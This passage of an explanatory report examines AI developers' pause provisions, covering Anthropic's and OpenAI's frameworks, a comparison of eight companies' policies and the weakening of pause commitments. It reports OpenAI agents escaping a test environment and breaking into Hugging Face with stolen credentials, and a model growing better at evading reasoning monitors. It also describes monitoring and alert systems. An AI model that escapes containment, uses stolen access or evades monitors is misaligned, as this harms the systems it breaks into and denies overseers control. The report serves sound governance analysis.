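The founders also have money at stake. Their controlling share pays them nothing, but Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that stake, and can do so without losing any control. If most of the founders can't agree on how to cast their vote, it is divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. A disagreement among the founders over board seats would thus give investors influence they otherwise lack. The founders' controlling share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, and Mowshowitz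 expects the Trust to run Anthropic after that.

Anthropic can afford a pause of a few weeks. By Mowshowitz's account, it was profitable and had $131 billion on hand at the time of the filing. But it had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, which it will have to pay for largely by selling access to its models, so a year-long pause might affect those plans.

### Thirty minutes to prove a false alarm

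Boards and trustees act too slowly to stop a model that is already breaking into a system. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes a rule that lets operating staff stop such activity without waiting for an executive.

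OpenAI's automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token, a word or piece of a word. They pass anything worrying to more capable automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and the reasoning it produced. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert gets the highest priority and OpenAI pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to establish "conclusively" that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

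Unlike most pause commitments, OpenAI's rule sets a deadline, specifies what happens when time runs out, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. If an alert arrives at night during an expensive training run and the logs are still ambiguous after half an hour, that ambiguity is enough reason to stop. Under an ordinary management process, the engineers might let the run continue while they looked for someone senior.

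The rule also has gaps. Together, the two half-hour periods could let a model keep running for about an hour after the monitors first notice a problem, which is a long time for software that can break into computers. Three teams receive the page, but OpenAI doesn't say which of them gives the order if they disagree. The phrase "expected to" is weaker than "must", and OpenAI may change the arrangement, which it calls its "current implementation".

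The rule also doesn't give anyone power over a product launch. It covers training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. It also covers all use of Astra with tools, a newer model that OpenAI later judged safe enough to release. Engineers can restart a stopped training run the next morning, with some computing time lost. A company can lose customers if it stops a launch, so executives have a much stronger reason to keep that decision for themselves.

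### The right to stop work

Workers at the Hanford nuclear site have broader stop-work authority than OpenAI's 30-minute rule provides, because that rule applies only after a monitoring system raises an alert. An OpenAI engineer who notices something the monitors missed still has to persuade someone to act.

But OpenAI's rule reduces a weakness of stop-work rights, which is that workers have to choose to use them. A worker has to halt the job in front of colleagues who want to finish it, and can always find a reason to watch for a few more minutes, so a written right is poor evidence that workers will use it. Under OpenAI's deadline, a pause is the expected response, so an engineer who orders one is following instructions. However, unlike the United Steelworkers' template, OpenAI's August announcement doesn't promise to protect staff who pause an expensive run over a false alarm, and most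 alerts in any sensitive system are false.

By July 2026, Anthropic's staff had an emergency system for reporting harmful uses of the company's products and a forum for general safety concerns, in addition to the anonymous channel for reporting policy breaches. The company also promises confidentiality so that people can speak up without fear of retaliation. Employees can use these channels to get a concern to someone with the authority to act, but reporting a dangerous launch does not by itself stop it.

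### Who can dismiss the person who objects?

The people who work most closely with the safety evidence have the least protection from management. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group work for the companies whose launches they may oppose, so management can appoint them, set their pay and dismiss them unless a policy provides otherwise. Directors and trustees are harder to remove, but they usually learn about problems from these same employees.

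OpenAI had lost several senior safety staff by the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists the recent departures of Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, its former head of mission alignment; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Whatever their reasons for leaving, a company that loses staff this senior has fewer people who can argue with the chief executive and expect to be heard.

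Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three more junior members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to independently audit the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the specific violations or connect them with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It said in a public statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

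The researchers denied wrongdoing in a four-page letter. Korbak said the company had told him only verbally that he lost his job because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of getting into an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed that all three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from the material he shared. The three also denied leaking concerns about Astra to a news site.

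These accounts don't establish retaliation. A company that guards dangerous technology has good reason to dismiss people who mishandle its secrets, and the accusation that Wang describes has no obvious connection to safety. But because OpenAI has not disclosed the details, nobody outside the company can rule it out. The episode also didn't directly test the authority to pause a release, since neither side said the three had tried to stop one.

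The firings could still make other employees less willing to object. Korbak said his meeting with the head of safety ended with a security guard taking his badge and walking him out. Colleagues who see that happen, and don't know why, have to guess which behaviour to avoid. Some will conclude that talking frankly to outside evaluators is dangerous, even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. The researchers said former colleagues were already "afraid to speak". They also worried that OpenAI would use the firings to justify giving METR less access. They urged the company to keep its promise to host embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors working inside a developer with access like an employee's.

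Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that the researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, among others. They had already lost their jobs by then. A company could instead require its safety committee's approval before dismissing senior safety staff, so that executives who want a launch could not alone remove the people resisting it. However, dismissing someone who really was leaking secrets would take longer.

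## How do the major AI developers' pause provisions compare?

A safety officer who wants to stop a release is in a much stronger position if company policy requires the stop. Eight major developers have published policies that provide for some kind of halt: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The policies differ on what should stop, and nearly all of them let the company judge when its safeguards are good enough to continue.

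### Which texts are in force

Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 24 February 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Four more versions followed. The last, version 3.4, came out on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

OpenAI's main policy, version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is older, dating from 15 April 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework, saying that recent models needed a broader approach. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dated from December 2023.

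OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December. In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework" to codify how it trains models safely. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for models OpenAI released in November, still uses the old framework's categories, so OpenAI launched those models under rules it had called too narrow three months earlier.

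OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet the requirements of California's law and the EU Code. It keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, which can go beyond the law, so an employee looking for OpenAI's pause rule has to read both.

METR's *Common Elements* comparison, published in December 2025, is the most useful guide to the other six companies, though any of them may have changed its policy since then. The comparison predates every version 3 of Anthropic's policy, so it describes version 2.2. It also doesn't cover OpenAI's legal framework.

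In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For Google DeepMind, Amazon and Nvidia, the end point follows from METR's definition of a halting condition as a commitment to stop if dangerous capabilities arrive before the right mitigations.

| Developer and text | Dangers covered | What triggers a halt | What stops | Force and end point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
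| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | The company's own decision, explained in a regular risk report | Development or deployment, with a review before internal use | Anthropic publishes its decision and judges whether to continue |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | A "High" or "Critical" rating without sufficient safeguards | Release at High; unprotected development too at Critical | Mandatory until OpenAI judges that it has reduced the risk enough |
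| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Cyberattacks, CBRN, manipulation, loss of control | Remaining risk above an acceptable level | Release; internal use in some cases | Mandatory until added safeguards reduce the risk enough |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (as of December 2025) | CBRN, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | A "Critical Capability Level" without adequate mitigations | Development and release | Ends when mitigations are in place |
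| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (as of December 2025) | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | A critical risk that Meta cannot mitigate | Development and release | "Will" stop development; ends if Meta finds a mitigation |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (as of December 2025) | CBRN, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | A risk that Microsoft cannot sufficiently mitigate | Development and release | "Will" pause until mitigation practices catch up |
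| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework (as of December 2025) | CBRN, cyberattacks, automated AI research | A "Critical Capability Threshold" without appropriate safeguards | Release only | Ends when safeguards are in place |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (as of December 2025) | Malicious use, loss of control | A "material and unjustifiable" risk, or a failed test on restricted questions | Release, and systems already running | "May" shut a system down; xAI decides |
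| Nvidia, Frontier AI Risk Assessment (as of December 2025) | Cyberattacks, CBRN, persuasion, unlawful discrimination at scale | Dangerous capabilities without adequate mitigations | Development only | Ends when mitigations are in place |

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's original policy did not allow the company to proceed until the protections for the next safety level were ready. An employee could in principle check those protections and say that the company had to stop.

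Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, gives argument a much larger role. It begins with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by a roadmap for Anthropic's own safety work and rules for its risk reports, including outside review. The old safety levels now appear only in appendix notes, and another appendix covers commitments related to competitors. Anthropic still has capability thresholds, but it must now use a risk report to justify its decision to continue developing and deploying its models.

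Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) illustrates such a case. One of its subjects is misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic divides its argument into eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that known misalignment would do little harm on average, and that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does would probably have been noticed. It then argues that its monitoring and security would probably limit the damage if it were wrong about some of this.

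A critic can challenge each of these claims separately, which is harder to do with a bare statement that a model is safe. But Anthropic uses terms such as "somewhat unlikely" in them, and careful readers of the same evidence can disagree about whether a catastrophe is unlikely enough. Under the 2023 rule, they would have argued about whether a model had passed a test and whether a set of protections was ready, which were easier questions to settle.

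The thresholds also change. The August report lists two adopted since the previous report, one for automated AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison with each new version, so outsiders can at least see what it has changed.

Anthropic's approach is broader than most in that the report discusses unreleased models and describes a review before the company uses a model internally. Anthropic also concludes that known or context-specific kinds of misalignment are more likely to cause a catastrophe through its own use of a model than through customers' use. If that is right, a policy that stops only releases does not address the larger part of that risk.

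### OpenAI's ratings and what they require

Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, a model rated High could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through an existing route, while a model rated Critical could open a new route. In biology, a High model gives a novice enough help to create a known threat. A Critical model either lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or makes a known or new threat from start to finish without human help.

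Under OpenAI's framework, as quoted by METR, the company does "not deploy" a model at the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. At the Critical level, it must also sufficiently minimise the risks during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

Neither a High nor a Critical rating by itself stops OpenAI from releasing a model. In November, OpenAI released two models, Astra and Sol, with what it described as its strongest safeguards yet. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that both were Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical threats. Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released with a High rating for AI self-improvement.

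The framework permits this if the safeguards are sufficient. Mowshowitz points out that in some tests the new Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning. OpenAI also found that the models had become easier to jailbreak, and only partly corrected this. Mowshowitz did not expect the precautions against self-improvement to be enough "if it mattered most". OpenAI disagreed, and its own rules leave that judgment to the company.

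The Frontier Governance Framework states that if the remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, "the model is not deployed" until OpenAI has added mitigations that sufficiently reduce the risk, but it is vague about what level is acceptable. For biological and chemical threats, OpenAI uses almost word for word the same definitions as in the Preparedness Framework, but calls the levels Tier 2 and Tier 3 instead of High and Critical. The change of name matters because no tier triggers a consequence by itself. OpenAI decides whether the risk is acceptable by considering the tier along with the safeguards and the probability and scale of harm.

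If OpenAI's testers found that a model still in training could design a new pathogen, they could cite a sentence in the Preparedness Framework that requires safeguards before development continues. They could only contribute to a "holistic judgment" under the legal framework.

OpenAI comes close to setting itself a cautious standard of proof in the legal framework. It reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. It also treats a one-off test as a minimum estimate of a model's abilities, since users may later get more out of the model. But the remark about thresholds describes past practice, so OpenAI could act differently next time without breaking a promise.

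### Training, internal use and release

METR lists nine companies with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. Six have both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati technology group G42. Amazon, xAI and the South Korean company Naver have conditions only for halting deployment. Nvidia and Magic have them only for halting development, and Cohere, which sells models to businesses, has neither.

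Amazon's framework would keep a model from customers if it was too dangerous to sell, but nothing in METR's comparison suggests that Amazon would have to stop training it. Staff might still be able to use the model, depending on what Amazon means by deployment. Even if the halt covered staff use, it would not prevent theft or an escape during training.

Nvidia's arrangement has the opposite weakness. Halting development prevents a release if the danger appears during training, but it does not help if someone discovers the danger in a finished model. Nvidia is also missing from METR's list of companies with capability thresholds. Nvidia rates risk by a model's capabilities, intended use and level of autonomy, so it is harder to predict when its halt would begin.

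METR's count of nine companies with provisions to halt deployment includes weak promises along with strong ones. Microsoft says it will pause and xAI says it may shut a system down, and METR counts both. Fewer than nine companies therefore had a firm commitment to halt deployment in December 2025.

Meta will stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold "and cannot be mitigated", but engineers seldom know that a problem has no solution. A team that hasn't found a fix but expects one next month can honestly say that nobody has shown mitigation to be impossible. A rule that required Meta to stop until it had a working mitigation would leave much less room for optimism.

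Few of the provisions deal clearly with models that people already use. METR calls its category conditions for halting "deployment plans", which suggests a launch that hasn't happened. xAI's clause does cover running systems, since it refers to shutting a system down. Anthropic's risk reports cover whether to continue deployment as well as whether to begin it.

OpenAI's legal framework requires it to record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risks might no longer hold. If EU law covers the model and a serious incident or a change in the model undermines those reasons, OpenAI will reassess the risk and update its report as appropriate. It also checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. OpenAI does not promise to suspend a model during these reviews, so customers could keep using it even if the reasons for accepting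 its risks no longer held.

### Dangerous compared with what?

A developer needs a baseline to judge whether its model makes an attack easier. The frameworks use different baselines, and as AI spreads, this may come to matter more than whether a framework uses "may" or "will".

For its High threshold in biology, OpenAI asks whether a model helps novices more than the tools available in 2021 would. Google DeepMind asks how much harm a model would add compared with a world without generative AI. Meta, as METR quotes it, asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of its threat scenarios.

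Suppose a rival publishes a model that can guide a beginner through making a known pathogen. A month later, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each finish a model that can do the same. OpenAI's and Google's models count as dangerous because neither company compares its model against the rival's. At Meta, someone can argue that the new model doesn't uniquely enable anything, since the beginner could use the rival's. That argument may be correct for that one release. But if every company reasoned this way, each release would make the next easier to justify, and the total danger could keep growing without anyone reaching a threshold.

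Meta's approach has some merit because withholding a model does little good if an equally capable one is free to download. Fixed comparisons will also eventually become outdated, since hardly anyone in 2030 will be planning an attack with the tools of 2021. But a fixed comparison is practical for a pause rule because a competitor can't change the result. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risks relative to competitors.

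### Harm to ordinary users

Most of the dangers in the table are predicted catastrophes. Only Nvidia lists an everyday harm, unlawful discrimination at scale. Cohere, which is not one of the eight, goes further and covers child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure computer code. These two companies wrote the most about everyday harm, but METR found that neither had conditions for halting deployment.

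OpenAI's legal framework defines severe harm to include the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident". This threshold is far lower than the thousands of deaths in the first safety frameworks, but it doesn't count harm that adds up across separate incidents. If a chatbot told people with chest pain to rest at home and 60 of them died over a year in different cities, the deaths wouldn't meet the threshold, because no single incident killed more than one person. The same number of deaths would meet it if they happened because a model had helped someone disable a hospital's computers.

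One category in OpenAI's framework, loss of control, could apply to a single victim because its definition includes autonomous conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. This might cover a model that blackmailed someone on its own initiative, but it would not cover one that gave someone bad advice.

OpenAI has a broad incident response plan that could deal with the chest pain cases. The company accepts reports from users, employees, regulators and the press. Response teams investigate, act to contain the incident "if necessary", and then work on the root cause. The framework doesn't state when containment becomes necessary, how long the teams have, or whether the product stays on sale in the meantime. OpenAI has given its teams the authority to act but has not obliged itself to pause.

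Anthropic handles ordinary harm outside its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic said in July 2026 that the RSP's thresholds covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The company studies discrimination, child safety and election integrity separately. It also tests its models against its Usage Policy, which sets out what customers may not do with them, and updates that policy as it learns how people use its products. The Usage Policy works well against fraudsters, because Anthropic can ban them. It is poorly suited to cases where someone follows every rule and is harmed because the model was wrong, since there is no customer to ban and the remedy would have to be a change to the model.

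Companies have a defensible reason to focus on catastrophes. Stelling and colleagues observe that older industries developed their safety practices by learning from accidents, which may not be possible if the accident is global or irreversible. A framework for such risks has to rely on prediction. Companies can learn from ordinary harms as they occur, so they can reasonably leave those to the teams that routinely fix products. The laws that apply to OpenAI's framework have a similar focus, and a company that writes its framework to comply with the law will tend to cover what the law covers.

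The disruption a pause would cause to business is probably part of the explanation too. A promise to halt before a catastrophe rarely interrupts business, because a catastrophe is rarely in prospect. But a product with hundreds of millions of users will be associated with a serious injury almost every day, and a company that promised to stop whenever this happened could hardly operate. A company can sincerely adopt a strict clause about biological weapons that it never expects to invoke, so the clause is weak evidence of how the company will treat a run of individual injuries.

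### Grading the frameworks

METR recorded whether each policy contained a given element. Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI tried to measure how fully each policy covered its elements. They scored twelve companies on 65 criteria, taken from an earlier proposal that drew on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 scores came with supporting quotations, the reasoning behind it and suggestions for improvement.

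The criteria fall into four groups. Risk identification covers finding dangers, including ones nobody has listed before. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how to measure risk and how much is too much. Risk treatment covers safeguards, and risk governance covers who decides and who checks.

| Group of criteria | Median company | Best score on every criterion, combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
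| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are for 2025 documents, so Anthropic's applies to a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026.

The right-hand column shows scores for a hypothetical company. For each criterion, Stelling and colleagues gave it the best score that any of the twelve companies had achieved. Its overall score is 51%, which is also the simple average of the four percentages in the column. A company could therefore score nearly three times the median by copying its rivals' best practices, but it would still miss about half the marks.

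It would do worst on risk analysis, which determines when a company must pause. In the scheme that Stelling and colleagues use, a company first states the greatest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It then pairs a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for safeguards. If a model shows the sign and the safeguards fall short of the standard, the company pauses until they meet it. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating the greatest risk they would accept. Without that figure, a company can't show that its thresholds are set correctly, even if they look precise.

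The scores on halting itself were a little better, with four companies getting half marks for a clear policy. METR lists nine companies with conditions for halting deployment, which suggests that at least five had written provisions too vague or too optional to earn half marks. The two studies are consistent because METR's list requires only a sentence about pausing, whereas Stelling and colleagues wanted one that would let an outsider predict what the company would do.

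The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was 0%, because only Anthropic had documented anything similar. These scores depend on what companies write down, so a company with a powerful head of safety could score zero if its framework doesn't mention the post, while a company could get credit for describing a post it has left vacant.

### What a score leaves out

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect what companies do, that they looked for the presence of commitments more than their quality, and that scoring involves subjective judgment. In 2026, companies have acted sometimes more and sometimes less cautiously than a reader of their frameworks would expect.

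Anthropic's July policy was still in force when Eadicicco reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, and the policy was unchanged two days later. Anyone grading the text would have given Anthropic the same score before and after one of its most significant deployment decisions. OpenAI has also stopped work for a reason that its capability thresholds don't describe. Immediately after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI halted the use of its most advanced models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or reach the internet with tools.

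The same break-in exposed a failing that no one could have found by reading the companies' policies. Constantin reports that OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. According to Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. It had concentrated its monitoring on the uses and training runs it considered most dangerous, which is a sensible way to use limited resources if the estimates of danger are right. Pause rules triggered by a capability rating have the same weakness. If a company rates a model too low, even a mandatory halt with a strict resumption test will never take effect.

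## Why have developers loosened their promises to pause?

Anthropic and OpenAI both cite competition. If one company pauses while its rivals continue, the market may go to the least careful developer. Anthropic rejected that reasoning in its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and accepted much of it two and a half years later.

### How Anthropic's wording changed

Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause applied regardless of what other companies did. In a footnote, Anthropic said it would measure a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI systems, to avoid a "race to the bottom". If rivals' models posed a catastrophic risk, that did "not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The one exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. A commercial rival with weak safeguards would be very unlikely to qualify.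 In such an emergency, Anthropic would consult governments before loosening its rules and publish its case for doing so as far as it could.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but loosened the testing that would trigger a pause. Anthropic moved its regular tests from every three months to every six and dropped the sixfold safety margin, because it didn't think the science could support a precise figure. It had also reviewed its own compliance and reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk minimal and concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking.

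By March 2025, Anthropic's policy contained both a detailed pause obligation and an exception to it. If Anthropic could not adequately protect a dangerous model, even with interim measures, it would withdraw the model from customers or delete the weights, depending on which protections were missing. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. But under a footnote, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. This exception dated from version 2.0, about sixteen months before the rewrite that drew most of the criticism.

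The March 2025 version of Anthropic's safety policy also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Anthropic said it did this because dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to the change when Claude Opus 4 became the first model to need the company's third level of protection. Without a definition of the fourth level, outsiders could not tell when the next pause was due.

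Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, removed the general obligation to pause. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For models that could automate AI research, for instance, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even the most powerful states couldn't steal or misuse the model. Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, and test its models' behaviour systematically. If its security still fell short of the recommendation, the company would have to publish an account of the risk, but it would not necessarily have to pause.

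In version 3.1, which followed in April, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where no commitment required it. The addition creates no new obligation, and the company described it as a clarification because it had always been free to pause.

| RSP version | What would make Anthropic stop | How rivals' conduct matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Protections for the next safety level are not ready | Only in an extreme emergency |
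| 2.0 and 2.1 (October 2024 and March 2025) | Required safeguards, or equally strong interim measures, are not ready | Anthropic may lower the required safeguards |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Either of two scenarios involving "highly capable" models | It determines whether Anthropic has any duty to delay |
| 3.1 to 3.4 (April to July 2026) | The same two scenarios, with a promise to consider pausing in others | As in 3.0 |

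### The delays that remain

Both remaining duties to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. In February, Anthropic defined these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

Under one duty, Anthropic must delay development and deployment as needed if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A pause could therefore end because a rival had caught up, even if the model were no safer than when the pause began. Anthropic doesn't specify how large a lead must be to count as significant.

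The other duty applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or is close to having, a highly capable model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then delay until its overall protection matches or exceeds theirs. If a single rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, the company promises a "significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

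Neither duty covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are each within weeks of a highly capable model. One rival has excellent safeguards and the other has almost none. Anthropic has no significant lead, and its competitors are not all careful, so it may go ahead even if it can't show that its own model is safe. Commercial pressure to go ahead would also be greatest in this situation.

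The definition of "highly capable" also determines when either duty can begin. Since July, Anthropic has counted a model as highly capable if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if automation had probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic specified that the second condition would not be met if AI tools were only keeping progress steady while other sources of progress slowed. It reasons that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch a sharp acceleration. But AI could be doing much of the company's research by then. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, but not automate research, would also fall outside both duties. Anthropic relies on a separate promise to maintain or improve its existing protections against that danger.

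### What replaced the pause

Anthropic replaced the general obligation with a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular risk reports. The roadmap sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy work. Anthropic calls them "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress" and says they are not hard commitments. The company will try not to lower a goal just because it can't reach it.

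Anthropic says it had met two of its goals by April. It had launched a set of ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. This is evidence that a roadmap gets work started, but starting a research project is much easier than producing security that would stop a government's hackers. If Anthropic misses a goal, it has to report the failure, but it can keep training and selling models.

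In its risk reports, Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision. The procedure is stricter if Anthropic relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its systems add little to a danger other developers have already created. The company must then compare itself with its competitors, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also both approve the report. The trustees therefore have something close to a veto in this one case, but the policy is voluntary and the board can amend it after consulting them.

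Outside reviewers can criticise a risk report but can't block a launch. Anthropic must commission a review if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, which asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. In April, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request a review and to approve the reviewers. In July, citing the sensitivity of some of the material, it guaranteed the fully unredacted report to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance.

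### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' answers

Anthropic argues that safety is a collective-action problem, in which the overall risk depends on what every developer does. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged in February that this situation had "not yet arisen". It gave up its obligation to pause in anticipation of the problem, before anyone had tested whether the obligation could be kept.

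The company also found lists of required controls too rigid for future models, whose dangers it couldn't specify in advance. That is a good reason to ask for a safety argument instead of a checklist, but not to go ahead when the argument fails.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new version from inside Anthropic, argues that the old one never bound the company as tightly as people thought. Anthropic could always revise it, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". The footnote about lowering safeguards supports this defence, but the 2023 text supports it much less, because in it Anthropic explicitly refused to treat rivals' models as an excuse.

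In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz thinks a *Wall Street Journal* headline about Anthropic dialling back its commitments under competitive pressure left a lot out but "doesn't seem wrong". He reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some have concluded no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything. He also asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

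Loosening these promises matters in practice because other people relied on the policies. GovAI notes that safety frameworks have served as a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Although an honest weak promise is better than a strong one a company expects to abandon, Anthropic made the strong promise in public, and people who chose to work there or to trust its example could not have known how long it would last.

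### Competitor exceptions at other companies

OpenAI introduced its competitor exception in April 2025, announcing in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the framework, OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It can then lower its own safeguards only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to prove that it is.

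OpenAI can't release a model rated High until its safeguards are sufficient, so the exception can end a pause by lowering the requirement. As an invented example, suppose OpenAI requires safeguards to block 99% of dangerous biology requests and is holding back a model that blocks only 90%. A rival then releases an equally capable model that blocks 60%. OpenAI could lower its requirement to 90% and release its model, which would still be far more protective than the rival's. OpenAI could argue that attackers would simply use the rival's less protected model, but its own release would give them a second system to try.

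Rivals can also influence a release less visibly. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group routinely considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI doesn't attach the exception's conditions to this step. A reckless competitor could therefore make it easier for OpenAI to approve a model without publicly announcing that anything had changed.

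OpenAI's formal exception is still tighter than Anthropic's current rule when the company knows little about a rival's safeguards. In that case, OpenAI's own requirements stay in place because it can't confirm that the rival is reckless, whereas Anthropic lacks the "strong evidence" that would oblige it to match the rival's protections. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment.

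Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This is looser than OpenAI's approach because it sets no comparable conditions. Meta's "uniquely enable" test can have a similar effect, because a model may not meet the test if a rival has already released an equally dangerous one.

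The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found in its July 2026 AI Safety Index that four companies had weakened or dropped their commitments to pause. For the 2025 editions of the index, the institute collected evidence from public documents and a questionnaire to companies. A panel of independent experts then gave each company letter grades in six areas, including safety frameworks, governance and existential safety. The grades depend on the panel's judgment, and the institute is not neutral about pauses, since it organised a 2023 open letter calling for one. Its finding about the commitments is easier to check than the grades because anyone can compare the old and new texts, and Anthropic's own documents confirm it.

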